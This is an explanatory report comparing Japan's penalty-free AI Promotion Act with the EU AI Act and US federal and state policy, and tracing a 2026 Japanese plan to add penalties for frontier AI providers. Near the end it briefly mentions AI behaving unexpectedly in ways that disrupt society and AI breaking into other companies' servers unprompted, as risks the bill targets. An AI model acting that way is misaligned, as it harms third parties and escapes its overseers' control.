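# How foreign analysts compare Japan's AI-friendly approach with the EU AI Act and US policy

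## What did Japan choose, and how do EU and US rules differ?

Japan governs artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through voluntary guidelines, older laws on matters such as privacy and copyright, and a 2025 statute commonly called the AI Promotion Act. The statute promotes the research, development and use of AI and carries no penalties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a binding regulation that imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. In the United States, policy comes from executive orders and state laws.

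From 2023 to 2025, think tanks, academics and law firms outside Japan compared the Japanese, EU and US approaches. Some saw Japan as a "third way" that other countries could copy. Others saw a regulatory gap, meaning either harm that Japanese rules fail to prevent or a mismatch with foreign rules that isolates Japanese firms. Jiji Press later reported, in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (27 November 2026), that a government panel had outlined a bill to add penalties to Japan's AI law.

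### Guidelines and existing laws

Soft law means guidelines, codes and standards that are not legally binding. Hard law means rules that a state can enforce, for instance by orders or fines. Japan has long relied on soft law, helped by its practice of administrative guidance, in which ministries steer companies through non-binding requests and advice.

Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer and former official of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, explained Japan's approach at *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*, a 2025 event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. By his account, the approach has hardly changed since about 2016. The government promotes AI, and each ministry regulates it within its own field. Non-binding guidance covers much of the rest, and officials revise it often and together with companies. The argument for regulating by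 field is that AI draws statistical conclusions from large data sets, so it tends to amplify old risks more than it creates new ones. Japan has therefore reformed its rules on self-driving cars, AI medical devices and credit assessment one at a time.

Terakawa and Sanz reject the claim that Japan's framework has nothing enforceable in it. In *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, they point out that breaches of older laws on privacy and copyright still bring legal penalties. But existing law can also favor developers. Since 2018, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act has let them train AI on protected works without permission, provided the aim is not to reproduce the works' expressive content.

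In addition to these laws, Japan has the AI Guidelines for Business, which the economy and communications ministries issued in April 2024 to replace several scattered documents. They cover companies that develop AI, build it into services, or use it in their work. Habuka described most such guidance as reference material, though he thought following it could sometimes lower a company's risk in a civil suit.

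The government's expert panel explained the reasoning for this approach in a draft of the AI Strategic Council's *Interim Report*, whose final version appeared in February 2025. The panel wrote that penalties make a rule effective, but they can hold back the field, and legislators need time to define exactly what they cover. Guidelines can change quickly but depend on companies' goodwill. The panel added that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new rule might make them more hesitant than it requires. It concluded that the law should step in only where voluntary effort cannot be expected. This conditional case for soft law leaves room for penalties if companies do not cooperate, including the foreign companies that supply much of the generative AI Japan uses.

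### "The most AI-friendly country in the world"

The slogan comes from the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024), which a project team in Japan's ruling party released in April 2024 with the phrase on its cover. Foreign writers often mistakenly credit the government, as The Diplomat did in *Can Japan Become the 'World's Most AI-friendly Country'?* (2024). The government soon adopted the phrase too. A version appeared in the AI Strategic Council's *Overviews of Interim Report* by February 2025, and that December the cabinet used it in the title of the opening chapter of its first national AI plan. The phrase does not appear in the AI Promotion Act.

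Japan's "AI-friendly" approach at first left room for new regulation. The party's white paper paired competitiveness with safety, and Habuka recalled that in early 2024 a party concept paper and then a Cabinet Office white paper recommended regulating large foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which many products run. A year later the expert panel had dropped the idea. Habuka gave three reasons: experts still struggled to assess the risks of advanced models; the United States had turned away from regulation while Europe worried about having too much of it; and the October 2024 election had left a fragmented parliament in which large reforms were hard to pass. He regards the retreat as a return to tradition after an exception in 2024. He may be right, but two of his three reasons are political circumstances that can change.

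### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the Act on 28 May 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*. Part of it took effect on 4 June. The rest, including the provisions on a new headquarters, took effect on 1 September, according to the office's page *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*.

Most of its 28 articles give instructions to the state. The official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), defines AI broadly, as technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, and does not sort it by risk. Under the principles in Article 3, Japan is to:

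- keep the ability to develop AI at home and make its AI industries more competitive, partly for national security;
- promote the whole chain from basic research to everyday use;
- ensure transparency and take other necessary measures, because misuse can facilitate crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement;
- try to lead international cooperation.

An Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including all other ministers, coordinates the work. It drafts the AI Basic Plan for the cabinet to decide on. The first plan, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), dates from 23 December 2025. Article 13 also requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, such as those of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative that began under Japan's presidency in 2023. Chambers' *AI Regulation in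 Japan*, a guide for lawyers and their clients, dates the government's approval of these guidelines to 19 December 2025.

Only Article 7 places duties on business in general. Companies that develop, provide or use AI are to "endeavor" to make active use of it, and they "must cooperate" with government measures. Terakawa and Sanz class the duty to cooperate as a best-efforts obligation, as does the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, in *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. The official translation uses stronger wording, but the difference is small in practice because the duty carries no sanction.

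Article 16 is the part of Japan's AI law that comes closest to supervision. It requires the state to collect information on AI trends, analyse cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights, and work out responses. Based on this work, the state is to give companies and others guidance, advice and information, or "take other necessary measures". The article contains no power to search premises, compel documents, order a change or impose a fine, and it does not expressly allow the government to name offenders. But Chambers describes naming as an available step, and the Future of Privacy Forum cites Japanese press reports that the government would probably have that authority. Any such authority would have to come from the phrase "other necessary measures".

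A supplementary provision requires the government to review the Act in light of foreign policy and social change. That review came early, in July 2026, when Japan's Cabinet Office kept the "AI-friendly" goal in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) but promised to review the Act continuously because of highly capable new models.

### The case for the Act: low investment, low use, public worry

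The Cabinet Office's outline justifies the law on the grounds that Japan lags in developing and using AI and that many citizens are concerned about it. The Future of Privacy Forum cites Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, which ranked Japan twelfth in the world for private funding of AI. The expert panel cited a survey in which only 13% of Japanese respondents thought they could use AI safely under current rules. In the same survey, 77% thought AI needed regulation, yet the law imposes few obligations.

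The figures on use come from yearly surveys by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In the 2023 survey, 46.8% of Japanese companies used generative AI in their work, against 84.7% in the United States and 72.7% in Germany, as Jiji Press reported in *生成AI、企業の47%利用 欧米と開き* (2024). Individual use was lower in all three countries, but the gaps were about the same in percentage points. The ministry's latest white paper, *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026), gives three years of results.

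| Individuals who have used generative AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.1% | 26.7% | 58.8% |
| United States | 46.3% | 68.8% | 75.6% |
| Germany | 34.6% | 59.2% | 75.6% |
| China | 56.3% | 81.2% | 93.6% |

The gap between Japan and the United States grew from 37 points to 42 and then fell to 17. Part of the latest rise in Japan's figure came from including people aged 15 to 19 in the survey for the first time; without them, the 2025 figure is 52.2%. Among Japanese companies, 86.4% used generative AI in 2025, up from 55.2% a year earlier, but they still trailed their American, German and Chinese counterparts, according to MLex's *Japan's AI adoption improves, but remains behind peers* (2026).

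It would be rash to credit the Act, because it reached full force only in September 2025 and did not remove any rule that had kept people from using AI. The ministry also asked people who do not use text generators why not, and in Japan 42.4% said they had no need of them and 38.8% said they did not know how to use them. Neither answer concerns regulation, so they give little reason to think that stricter rules would have kept the public from using AI, though light rules may still matter to investors and developers.

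### The EU AI Act and US policy

The EU AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and it enforces its rules with fines. It bans a few uses outright and requires systems it classes as high-risk to pass assessments before they reach the market. A lower tier of systems faces mainly transparency duties, and most other software falls outside these categories. Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and disclose information about training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations).

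The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the main starting date for the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. Comparisons from 2025 between Japan and the full EU system therefore included many EU rules that companies did not yet have to follow.

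American policy changed direction more sharply. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed for American dominance in AI and directed federal agencies to remove rules that slow the technology.

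States have moved toward regulation instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It also uses the 10^26 threshold from the Biden order. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 was still in force in late 2026.

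| | Japan | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Promote AI while limiting risk | Protect health, safety and rights within a single market | Federal: technological lead. States: transparency and safety |
| Binding duties on companies | Cooperation, without penalties; existing laws apply in full | Duties by risk tier, plus duties for general-purpose models | Existing federal laws; state laws such as SB 53 |
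| Scope | All AI, with no risk classes | AI on the EU market, sorted by risk | Varies by state; SB 53 covers the most advanced models |
| Enforcing body | None for the Act itself; ministries enforce existing laws | Commission for general-purpose models, mainly national authorities for the rest | Federal agencies; state authorities, in California the attorney general |

### Who makes the comparisons

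Much of what foreign readers learn about Japan's policy comes from people inside the Japanese system. The clearest example is Habuka, who wrote white papers at the economy ministry on "agile governance", the idea that rules should change continuously along with technology. His host at CSIS called those papers the foundation of Japanese AI governance policy. He now teaches at Kyoto University and heads the AI Governance Association, whose members are nearly 100 companies, most of them Japanese. These ties don't make him wrong, and he is candid about the politics, but he helped design the policy he describes to CSIS readers and speaks for companies subject to it. CSIS also published Ichikawa's *Japan's AI Governance Strategy* (2025), which traces the policy's history and recommends how Japan should work with the United States. Terakawa and Sanz, who write favourably of Japan's "distinct path",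 both work in the technology business.

Law firms form a second group. Japan-admitted attorneys at Mori Hamada wrote the chapter on the country in Legal 500's *Japan* (2025), an international guide. The global firm Hogan Lovells offers *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) to help businesses anticipate compliance problems. Lawyers writing for such readers have much more reason to be exact about what a company must do than to ask whether the public needs more protection.

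Fewer of the assessments come from people with no obvious stake. One is the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act*, a short commentary by a doctoral student at Purdue University. Another is the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis, which compares Japan with the EU and South Korea and treats the three as separate models. The Forum notes, however, that it worked from a machine translation of the Act.

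## Is Japan's approach a third way between the EU and the United States?

Calling Japan's approach a "third way" can mean that Japan regulates AI more than the United States and less than the EU, or that it has a distinct model that other governments could adopt. Foreign assessments give little support to the first claim and more to the second, although the features that make Japan's model distinct also make it hard to copy.

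### Is Japan in the middle?

Habuka's CSIS paper, *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7*, sorted the G7 countries into two groups, with none in between. France, Germany, Italy and Canada were moving towards comprehensive laws with significant sanctions, while Japan, Britain and the United States relied on non-binding guidance and rules for particular sectors. Habuka thought the United States might move towards comprehensive law if Congress passed a bill on algorithmic accountability, so in 2023 it was a likelier candidate than Japan for a middle position.

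The Future of Privacy Forum uses the term "middle course" for South Korea rather than Japan. The Korean law bans nothing, but it imposes duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare and energy, including risk management plans and human oversight. Its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), compared with as much as €35 million or 7% of global turnover in the EU. South Korea is far closer to Japan than to the EU in the size of its fines, but it gives companies specific legal duties, while Japan's Act creates hardly any.

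Japan, which has an AI act without penalties, looks like a midpoint between the EU and the United States only if the comparison leaves out American state laws such as California's SB 53. In late 2026, Japan had no comparable law in force.

### What is distinct about the Japanese model?

The case for a distinct Japanese model starts from a problem all three governments share, which is that laws cannot keep up with AI. At the CSIS event in March 2025, Habuka said that the United States relies on the market to fill the gap, while the EU relies on rulemaking. In Japan, companies act voluntarily, and the government supports them with guidance and collects information about good practice and serious incidents.

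Habuka developed the argument later that year in *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, published by CSIS. A company that supplies high-risk AI in the EU breaks the law if it skips a required step, such as setting up a risk management system, even if nobody is harmed. Japanese guidance recommends similar steps, but officials decide whether to enforce existing law based on whether harm has occurred. The contrast is useful but slightly overstated, because Japan's sector rules can require procedures too. Habuka's 2023 CSIS paper noted that Japanese financial law makes high-speed algorithmic traders register, manage their risks and keep transaction records.

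Habuka found the rules in Japan and the United States much alike, since both countries regulate AI by sector and use, but he found that their aims differ. The United States seeks technological dominance under its AI Action Plan, whereas Japan wants public trust and rules that work between countries with different values. The Action Plan also calls for deleting references to diversity and climate change from a federal AI risk framework, and Habuka found no comparable interference with content in Japanese policy. These are differences in foreign and industrial policy, and they hardly amount to a different way of regulating AI companies.

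Nils Lölfing and Aya Saito, lawyers at the international firm Bird & Bird, also play down the contrast with Europe. In *Japan's New AI Act*, they first contrast Japan's emphasis on innovation and voluntary cooperation with the EU's emphasis on risk and fines. They then point out that Japan's AI Guidelines for Business address many of the same issues as the EU rules, such as transparency, bias and data protection, and that the EU also spends heavily on promoting AI.

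The lawyers still see a trade-off between flexibility and certainty. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, EU legislators had to add a new category for general-purpose models to their draft, and officials can revise guidelines faster than that. But a company with only principles to follow may not know how much it needs to do, and the lawyers concede that this ambiguity could hold back innovation. They advise multinationals to build their compliance on the EU's detailed requirements and then adapt it to Japanese guidance. EU rules would shape most of the compliance work for a company that takes this advice, however distinctive Japan's approach may be.

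Japan's reliance on soft law is typical of the jurisdictions without a frontier AI developer that were compared in a 2026 study, and the EU is the exception. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which covers both Japan and the EU, found that only 22% of the provisions it identified are legally binding. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

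Voluntary guidelines may work unusually well in Japan. Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo make this argument in a 2026 review for the journal *Risk Sciences*, which the journal's publisher, KeAi Publishing, summarised in *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*. They argue that the guidelines constrain companies because of the combined effect of Japan's tradition of administrative guidance, companies' concern for compliance and reputation, and close ties between ministries and organised business. If they are right, a government that copied Japan's guidelines without having similar institutions might not get the same compliance, which is a serious problem for anyone who recommends Japan as a model for other countries.

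### How much does culture explain?

Tagui Ichikawa, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, relies more on culture in CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains: Japan's AI Governance Strategy* (June 2025), which the Japanese government helped to fund. Ichikawa separates the ordinary social risks of a new technology from the fear that a future artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above human level, could threaten humanity. Ichikawa argues that the Japanese public feels less of that fear than Western publics do, so hardly anyone in Japan calls for strong precautionary rules across all sectors. Habuka adds that Japanese people are more at ease with a "horizontal relationship" between humans and machines. He thinks this helps explain why Japan, unlike the EU, does not require human oversight of high-risk AI.

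The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* uses Stanford University data to document Japanese pessimism about AI, and Wang and Yokoyama describe public trust in it as notably low. These findings do not refute Ichikawa, because people can be relaxed about a distant superintelligence and still distrust their bank's chatbot. But they make culture a poor explanation for light rules on current AI products, especially since most respondents in the survey that Japan's expert panel cited wanted regulation.

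Ichikawa's institutional reasons are more persuasive. Precautionary rules are hard to enact in the Japanese legal system, and rigid laws are difficult to adjust later. Japan also lacks the market power that lets the United States set standards and the EU's ability to promote its own standards worldwide. It has therefore focused on interoperability, the ability of different national rules to work together.

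### A "marked departure" or a "consistent" policy?

In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (February 2025), Habuka described the expert panel's new policy as a "marked departure" from the plans of early 2024 to regulate large foundation models. Later that year, in his CSIS paper on agile governance, he called Japan's position "consistent and stable". Both descriptions can be right because the 2024 plans never became law, so dropping them changed what politicians intended but not the rules.

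According to Ichikawa's CSIS paper, the ruling party's project team outlined a bill in 2024 that would have made businesses notify the government about advanced AI systems and report on them. The party did not want other countries to accuse Japan of inadequate legislation if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world, and Ichikawa doubts that reducing risks inside Japan was the main motive. Habuka also thinks that developments in the EU, the United States and other allies probably influenced the plans. On these accounts, Japan moved towards regulation when its allies did and turned back when they did. That looks more like following than like an independent model, although the ruling party's loss of its majority and business worries about innovation also played a part.

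The panel had already published its draft when DeepSeek, a cheap and capable Chinese model, startled the industry in January 2025, so DeepSeek does not explain the turn. In the draft, the panel rejected regulating models by size and said that any future rules should follow actual risks. But according to Habuka's February paper for CSIS, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told the Diet that the coming law would let the state start with administrative guidance and take tougher measures if that proved insufficient.

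The rules Japan had in force from about 2016 to 2025 can therefore fairly be called "consistent", but people could not reliably predict from that what the government would do once circumstances changed, as the plan for penalties in November 2026 showed.

### Did the EU and the United States move towards Japan?

By 2025 Japan, the EU and the United States all talked about AI mainly in terms of competitiveness. Habuka traced the European shift to the Draghi report, a study of the EU's weak competitiveness, and to the Commission's later promises of simpler and lighter regulation. Ichikawa counted the United States, Canada, Britain and the EU among those deregulating. Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, went further and argued that the EU AI Act had faltered because of repeated delays and fragile political support for enforcing it against frontier developers.

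The common ground is narrower than this suggests. In his comparison of the three, Habuka found that they all:

- give priority to AI research and skills;
- want government offices to use AI themselves;
- fund scientific methods for evaluating risk;
- rely on partnerships between the state and industry.

None of these is a legal duty on a company. The EU has given companies some relief by postponing obligations, and it has proposed simplifying them, but its law is still binding and carries large fines.

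The EU moved slightly towards Japan's approach. In the United States, the federal government returned to the light regulation that Habuka had seen there in 2023, then adopted aims that Japan does not share, while California and other states moved towards heavier regulation.

Japan's approach is changing too. On 10 July 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi presented the draft of the second AI Basic Plan and promised to review the AI Promotion Act and strengthen the country's AI Safety Institute so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI. If the Diet passes the penalties now in preparation, some of the convergence will come from Japan moving towards harder law.

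### Has promotion worked?

Japan's government justified the Act by pointing to low AI use and low investment, so it is fair to judge the policy by changes in both. Wang and Yokoyama report that personal use of generative AI has risen sharply since the Diet passed the Act, and that the share of firms trying it has come close to international levels. But the gap in actual deployment between large firms and small and medium-sized ones has not narrowed, and firms still rate their own progress in digital transformation near the bottom of the scale.

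Their explanation is that trying AI and reorganising a business around it are different problems. Wang told KeAi Publishing, "Promotional instruments lower the cost of trying." Such measures do not supply the money, technical staff or managerial authority a company needs to replace old systems and redesign its work, and smaller firms are short of all three.

Other surveys mostly fit this account, though their numbers vary widely. The research company Teikoku Databank surveyed 10,312 firms in March 2026 and found that 34.5% used generative AI, according to Kyodo News' *Over 60% of Japanese firms with more than 1,000 workers* (2026). The share was 63.6% among firms with more than 1,000 employees and 29.6% among those with five or fewer. The communications ministry's figure for 2025 was 86.4% of companies. The two surveys probably reached different kinds of firms or defined use differently,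 so neither figure should be cited alone as Japan's adoption rate.

*How Has Generative AI Spread among Companies*, a study from Tokyo's government-affiliated Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), found that in December 2024 adoption was similar in firms with one to five employees and those with six to 20, and only a few percentage points higher in medium-sized firms. These small differences can be reconciled with the finding about size if the large gap is between medium-sized firms and those with thousands of employees. RIETI attributes them to generative AI needing less investment and preparation than older information technology. That explanation also supports the distinction that Wang and Yokoyama draw, because a small firm can easily buy a subscription without changing how it works.

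The surveys by Wang and Yokoyama's team point to another obstacle. In a comparison of several countries, Japanese respondents scored among the highest on objective tests of AI knowledge but had the least confidence in their own understanding. The team concludes that Japanese reluctance is mostly about trust and much less about accepting the technology. These findings may help explain why so many non-users told the communications ministry that they did not know how to use AI. If so, additional basic teaching about AI may do less good than clear evidence that particular products are reliable.

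### What the Act cannot take credit for

None of these surveys isolates the effect of the Act, and the timing is a reason not to give it much credit. In *Early Adoption of Generative AI among SMEs*, Konishi and Kubo (2026) used payment records from about 87,000 small and medium-sized firms between 2022 and 2025, and found that generative AI began spreading rapidly in late 2022, more than two years before the Diet passed the Act. The Act was fully in force for only the last four months of 2025. Personal use was also rising in other countries, and products improved everywhere.

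Much of the practical help also came from outside the bill. Habuka explained at the CSIS event that the bill contained no specific subsidies, and that the economy ministry was already giving selected AI developers access to computing power at very low cost. In a campaign that began in 2021, the government had also revised 7,983 of 8,162 "analog" rules by the end of May 2025. These rules required things like visual inspections or a person on site. In his later CSIS paper, Habuka points out that the revisions still left companies unsure which AI systems could replace the human inspector, and who would be liable if one failed. For those companies, a clearer rule might encourage AI use more than having no rule.

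The Act may still have helped by signalling political support and by giving the prime minister's headquarters authority over competing ministries, though nobody has measured either effect. The Future of Privacy Forum cautions that a country's regulatory model does not by itself determine whether it attracts investment, since data, computing power, talent and ease of doing business also matter.

### The measures of 2026

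In the second AI Basic Plan of 14 July 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office acknowledged that the country's gaps with other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025. But the communications ministry's survey for 2025, published ten days later, showed that the gap with the United States in personal AI use had narrowed. The Cabinet Office may well still be right about investment.

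The plan shifts the goal from getting people to try AI to "AI transformation", in which organisations rethink their decisions and operations on the assumption that AI is available. It offers small and medium-sized firms subsidies and hands-on help, which is at least aimed at the problem Wang and Yokoyama identified. It also favours AI for particular industries and for robots, where Japan hopes to use its manufacturing data. The cabinet will revise the plan every year for the foreseeable future and track progress with benchmarks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026).

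Japan's government offices are meant to set an example in using AI. MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* (2026) reports that about 90% of agencies were using generative AI by September 2025, most of them through general-purpose models from Amazon and Anthropic. The government's plan puts the number of officials with access to its own AI service at 180,000 and calls for more use of models developed in Japan.

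The most concrete change was to privacy law. On 10 July 2026 the Diet revised the law on personal information to let businesses collect and share personal data without consent if they use it only for statistical analysis or AI development. The exemption extends to criminal records, race and medical history, which some opposition parties had wanted to exclude. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026), a Jiji Press report, adds that companies that unlawfully obtain or use personal data will have to pay a penalty equal to their illegal profit. The penalty applies only in serious cases affecting more than 1,000 people, a limit that reflects business concerns.

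Habuka had predicted that looser consent rules would be a major advantage for AI developers, but he also asked who would ensure that companies used the data only for the permitted purposes. The new penalty partly addresses this concern, though opposition parties called it insufficient. The revision takes effect within two years of promulgation, so it cannot explain any of the adoption recorded so far. It also complicates the view that Japan promotes AI without sanctions, because the Diet loosened the consent rules and added a penalty in the same law.

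Wang and Yokoyama warn that a statute written to promote AI may make AI harder to regulate later, though they see the yearly revision of the plan as a way to adjust without reopening the law. Their warning has not yet come true. Weeks after KeAi published its summary, a government panel proposed reopening the Act and adding penalties.

In the same month, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) that the government will use its revised national security documents to declare its aim of making Japan a leading AI nation after the United States and China, and to call for less reliance on foreign AI. Being "third" in this sense is a matter of industrial rank, which Japan could achieve or miss under almost any of the regulatory models that foreign analysts have compared.

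## Does the absence of penalties leave a regulatory gap?

Critics say Japan's approach may provide weak protection against harm and may isolate Japanese companies because it differs from foreign rules. There is little evidence of isolation, but the evidence of weak protection grew much stronger in November 2026, when a government working group recorded that some companies had not cooperated with official investigations.

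### Do light rules isolate Japanese companies?

Japan's ruling party warned of isolation in 2023, and some foreign analysts shared the worry. Adam Bartley, Aiden Warren and Charles Hunt, security scholars at RMIT University in Melbourne, wrote that year that Japan's approach often conflicted with Western regulation, which made international cooperation harder. In their October 2024 article for The Diplomat, they described a concern that rules too different from those of the EU and the United States would hurt Japanese businesses. They cited "one account" that Japanese AI companies risked export restrictions and other limits in both markets because Japan seemed too lax about ethics.

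The three scholars gave no example of a company that had met such a restriction, and the mechanism is doubtful because the EU AI Act applies to systems on the EU market wherever the provider is based. A Japanese company that sells a high-risk system in Europe has to meet the EU's requirements however strict Japan's own rules and penalties are. The worry about the US has been much less convincing since January 2025, when the federal government turned against AI regulation.

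A smaller but more plausible problem is that companies used to loose guidance at home may have to build documentation and testing from scratch when they expand abroad. Privacy law could also matter more than AI law here. The EU has let personal data flow freely to Japan since 2019 because it considers Japanese privacy protection equivalent to its own. In July 2026 the Diet passed an exemption for AI development that might call that judgement into question.

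### Why companies might comply without penalties

*Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) gives the fullest defence of voluntary compliance. Kyoko Yoshinaga, who teaches at Keio University, wrote it for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank. She argues that people who call the Japanese approach "hands-off" misunderstand how administrative guidance works. Companies follow guidelines because they expect bad publicity, the loss of government support, or stricter regulation later if they don't. Ministries also invite leading companies onto the commissions that draft the guidelines, which implicitly commits those companies to the result. In her view, Japanese companies fear damage to their reputation far more than legal penalties.

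Government purchasing also gives suppliers that want public contracts some commercial reason to follow the principles of the AI Guidelines for Business, although no law requires it. In May 2025 Japan's Digital Agency issued a guideline that applies those principles to the state's own procurement of generative AI.

Yoshinaga also points to binding laws. One requires large digital platforms to deal fairly with the businesses that use them, which makes the platforms' algorithms more transparent. Another, the Road Traffic Act, allows highly automated driving only under certain conditions. The privacy and copyright laws, which she doesn't mention, are also binding. But all these laws deal with particular uses and kinds of injury, and none requires the developer of a general-purpose model to check before release whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

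Yoshinaga explains why companies would comply but gives no figures on how many do. Some of the pressures she lists also depend on the state being ready to act. A company that fears stricter regulation later is responding to the prospect of hard law. She accepts this in her conclusion, writing that the model rests on trust and that the government may need stronger measures if trust fails.

The current Act probably allows officials to name companies publicly, which could in principle replace a fine. Being named might well hurt a bank or carmaker with a Japanese brand to protect more than a modest fine would. But this only works if officials are willing to publish names.

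### Do the same pressures work on foreign developers?

Most of this pressure comes from long relationships between Japanese ministries and Japanese companies. A developer in California or China may not need Japanese subsidies and may care much more about its standing in larger markets. Yoshinaga writes that foreign companies that ignore guidelines could face operational restrictions or tighter oversight, but she gives no example. The AI Promotion Act also gives officials no power to restrict companies' operations.

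The Japanese government saw this problem before it wrote the Act. In December 2024 its expert panel called for legislation so that the state could seek information from companies "in Japan and abroad" when something serious went wrong, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). The Act that the Diet then passed requires companies to cooperate but sets no penalty for those that refuse.

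Habuka, who generally defends the Japanese approach, warned that without penalties, companies that cooperate may attract criticism for what they disclose, while those that refuse escape scrutiny. That would give companies a reason to keep quiet, or to say less next time if they had already answered honestly.

Foreign developers differ on how much oversight they want. Six companies spoke at a government hearing on 11 November 2026 about changing the law, including Google and the Japanese arms of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's representatives called developers' voluntary efforts insufficient and asked for clear rules and government supervision, limited to developers of the most advanced models. They wanted binding duties to report serious incidents and to publish a risk report every six months. Google's representatives asked the government to avoid "rigid" rules and any duties that apply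 before a product's release, and to limit incident reports to cases of serious actual harm in Japan. OpenAI's submission is not public.

### What happened when the state asked questions

The hearing was part of a review by a seven-member working group that Japan's Cabinet Office set up in October 2026. The group, led by the constitutional lawyer George Shishido of the University of Tokyo, circulated an outline of its conclusions on 18 November. *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the group wrote that the state had conducted investigations under Article 16 of the Act, which covers gathering information and giving advice, and that some companies had not cooperated.

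This is the best available evidence on whether the Act works without penalties, but it is only one sentence. The group did not identify the companies or the investigations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies were foreign, how many there were, or whether anyone was harmed because officials lacked the information. Still, the evidence disproves the strongest version of the defence, that guidance and reputation make legal compulsion unnecessary. The outline also left the companies unnamed, even though public naming was supposed to take the place of a fine.

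Members had raised other weaknesses at their first meeting, on 28 October. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) summarises the minutes, which do not name the speakers. One comment was that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places and not in others. Another was that Article 16 assumes someone's rights have already been infringed, so it is unclear whether officials may demand a report when harm is only likely. A third was that industry-specific laws apply close to the point where people use AI, so no rules cover the development and testing of models.

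The last two problems would remain even if every company cooperated fully. They matter most for rare, severe harms, about which Wang and Yokoyama also urged caution in their *Risk Sciences* review. A regulator can learn from a hundred faulty credit decisions how to prevent later ones, but it can't sensibly wait for a biological attack before acting.

### The 2026 proposal

The working group decided to fill the gap narrowly. At the 11 November meeting, its secretariat sorted AI by whether a system exceeds some level of capability and whether the danger is one of a few specified risks. The secretariat saw a strong need for hard law only when both are true. Existing laws and guidelines would handle everything else.

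By 18 November the group had specified two kinds of risk: the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that seriously disrupts society. Providers of highly capable AI services would have to take safety measures against these risks, report serious harm, and answer official requests for information. The state could recommend better safeguards and then order them. The law would cover foreign providers "as a matter of course" if people in Japan used their services to a certain extent.

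The group called it inappropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such and saw no need to change the policy of promoting it. It therefore proposed "indirect" penalties. A provider would become liable for defying an order to improve poor safeguards or for breaking its duty to report, but not merely for having poor safeguards.

A government AI panel presented the outline of a bill on 27 November. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* that the rules on preventing cyberattacks were apparently written with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. According to the Chinese site IT之家's summary of a Kyodo News report, providers would have to, for example, make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers unprompted. The bill would not penalize people who only use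 AI.

The server example is reminiscent of Yoshinaga's suggestion a year earlier to revive "controllability", a principle that Japan put to the G7 in 2016. Sanae Takaichi, the minister who proposed it then, now oversees the revision of the Act as prime minister.

IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026) relays an earlier Kyodo report that described the plan's purpose as dealing with "malicious" companies that refuse to talk to the government. On that reading, Japan is keeping its soft-law approach of administrative guidance and adding a sanction for companies that ignore it. But the duty to take safety measures is new and would also apply to cooperative companies. That duty goes beyond enforcing existing requests and brings Japan closer to the plans for large foundation models that it dropped in 2024.

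### How large would the fines be?

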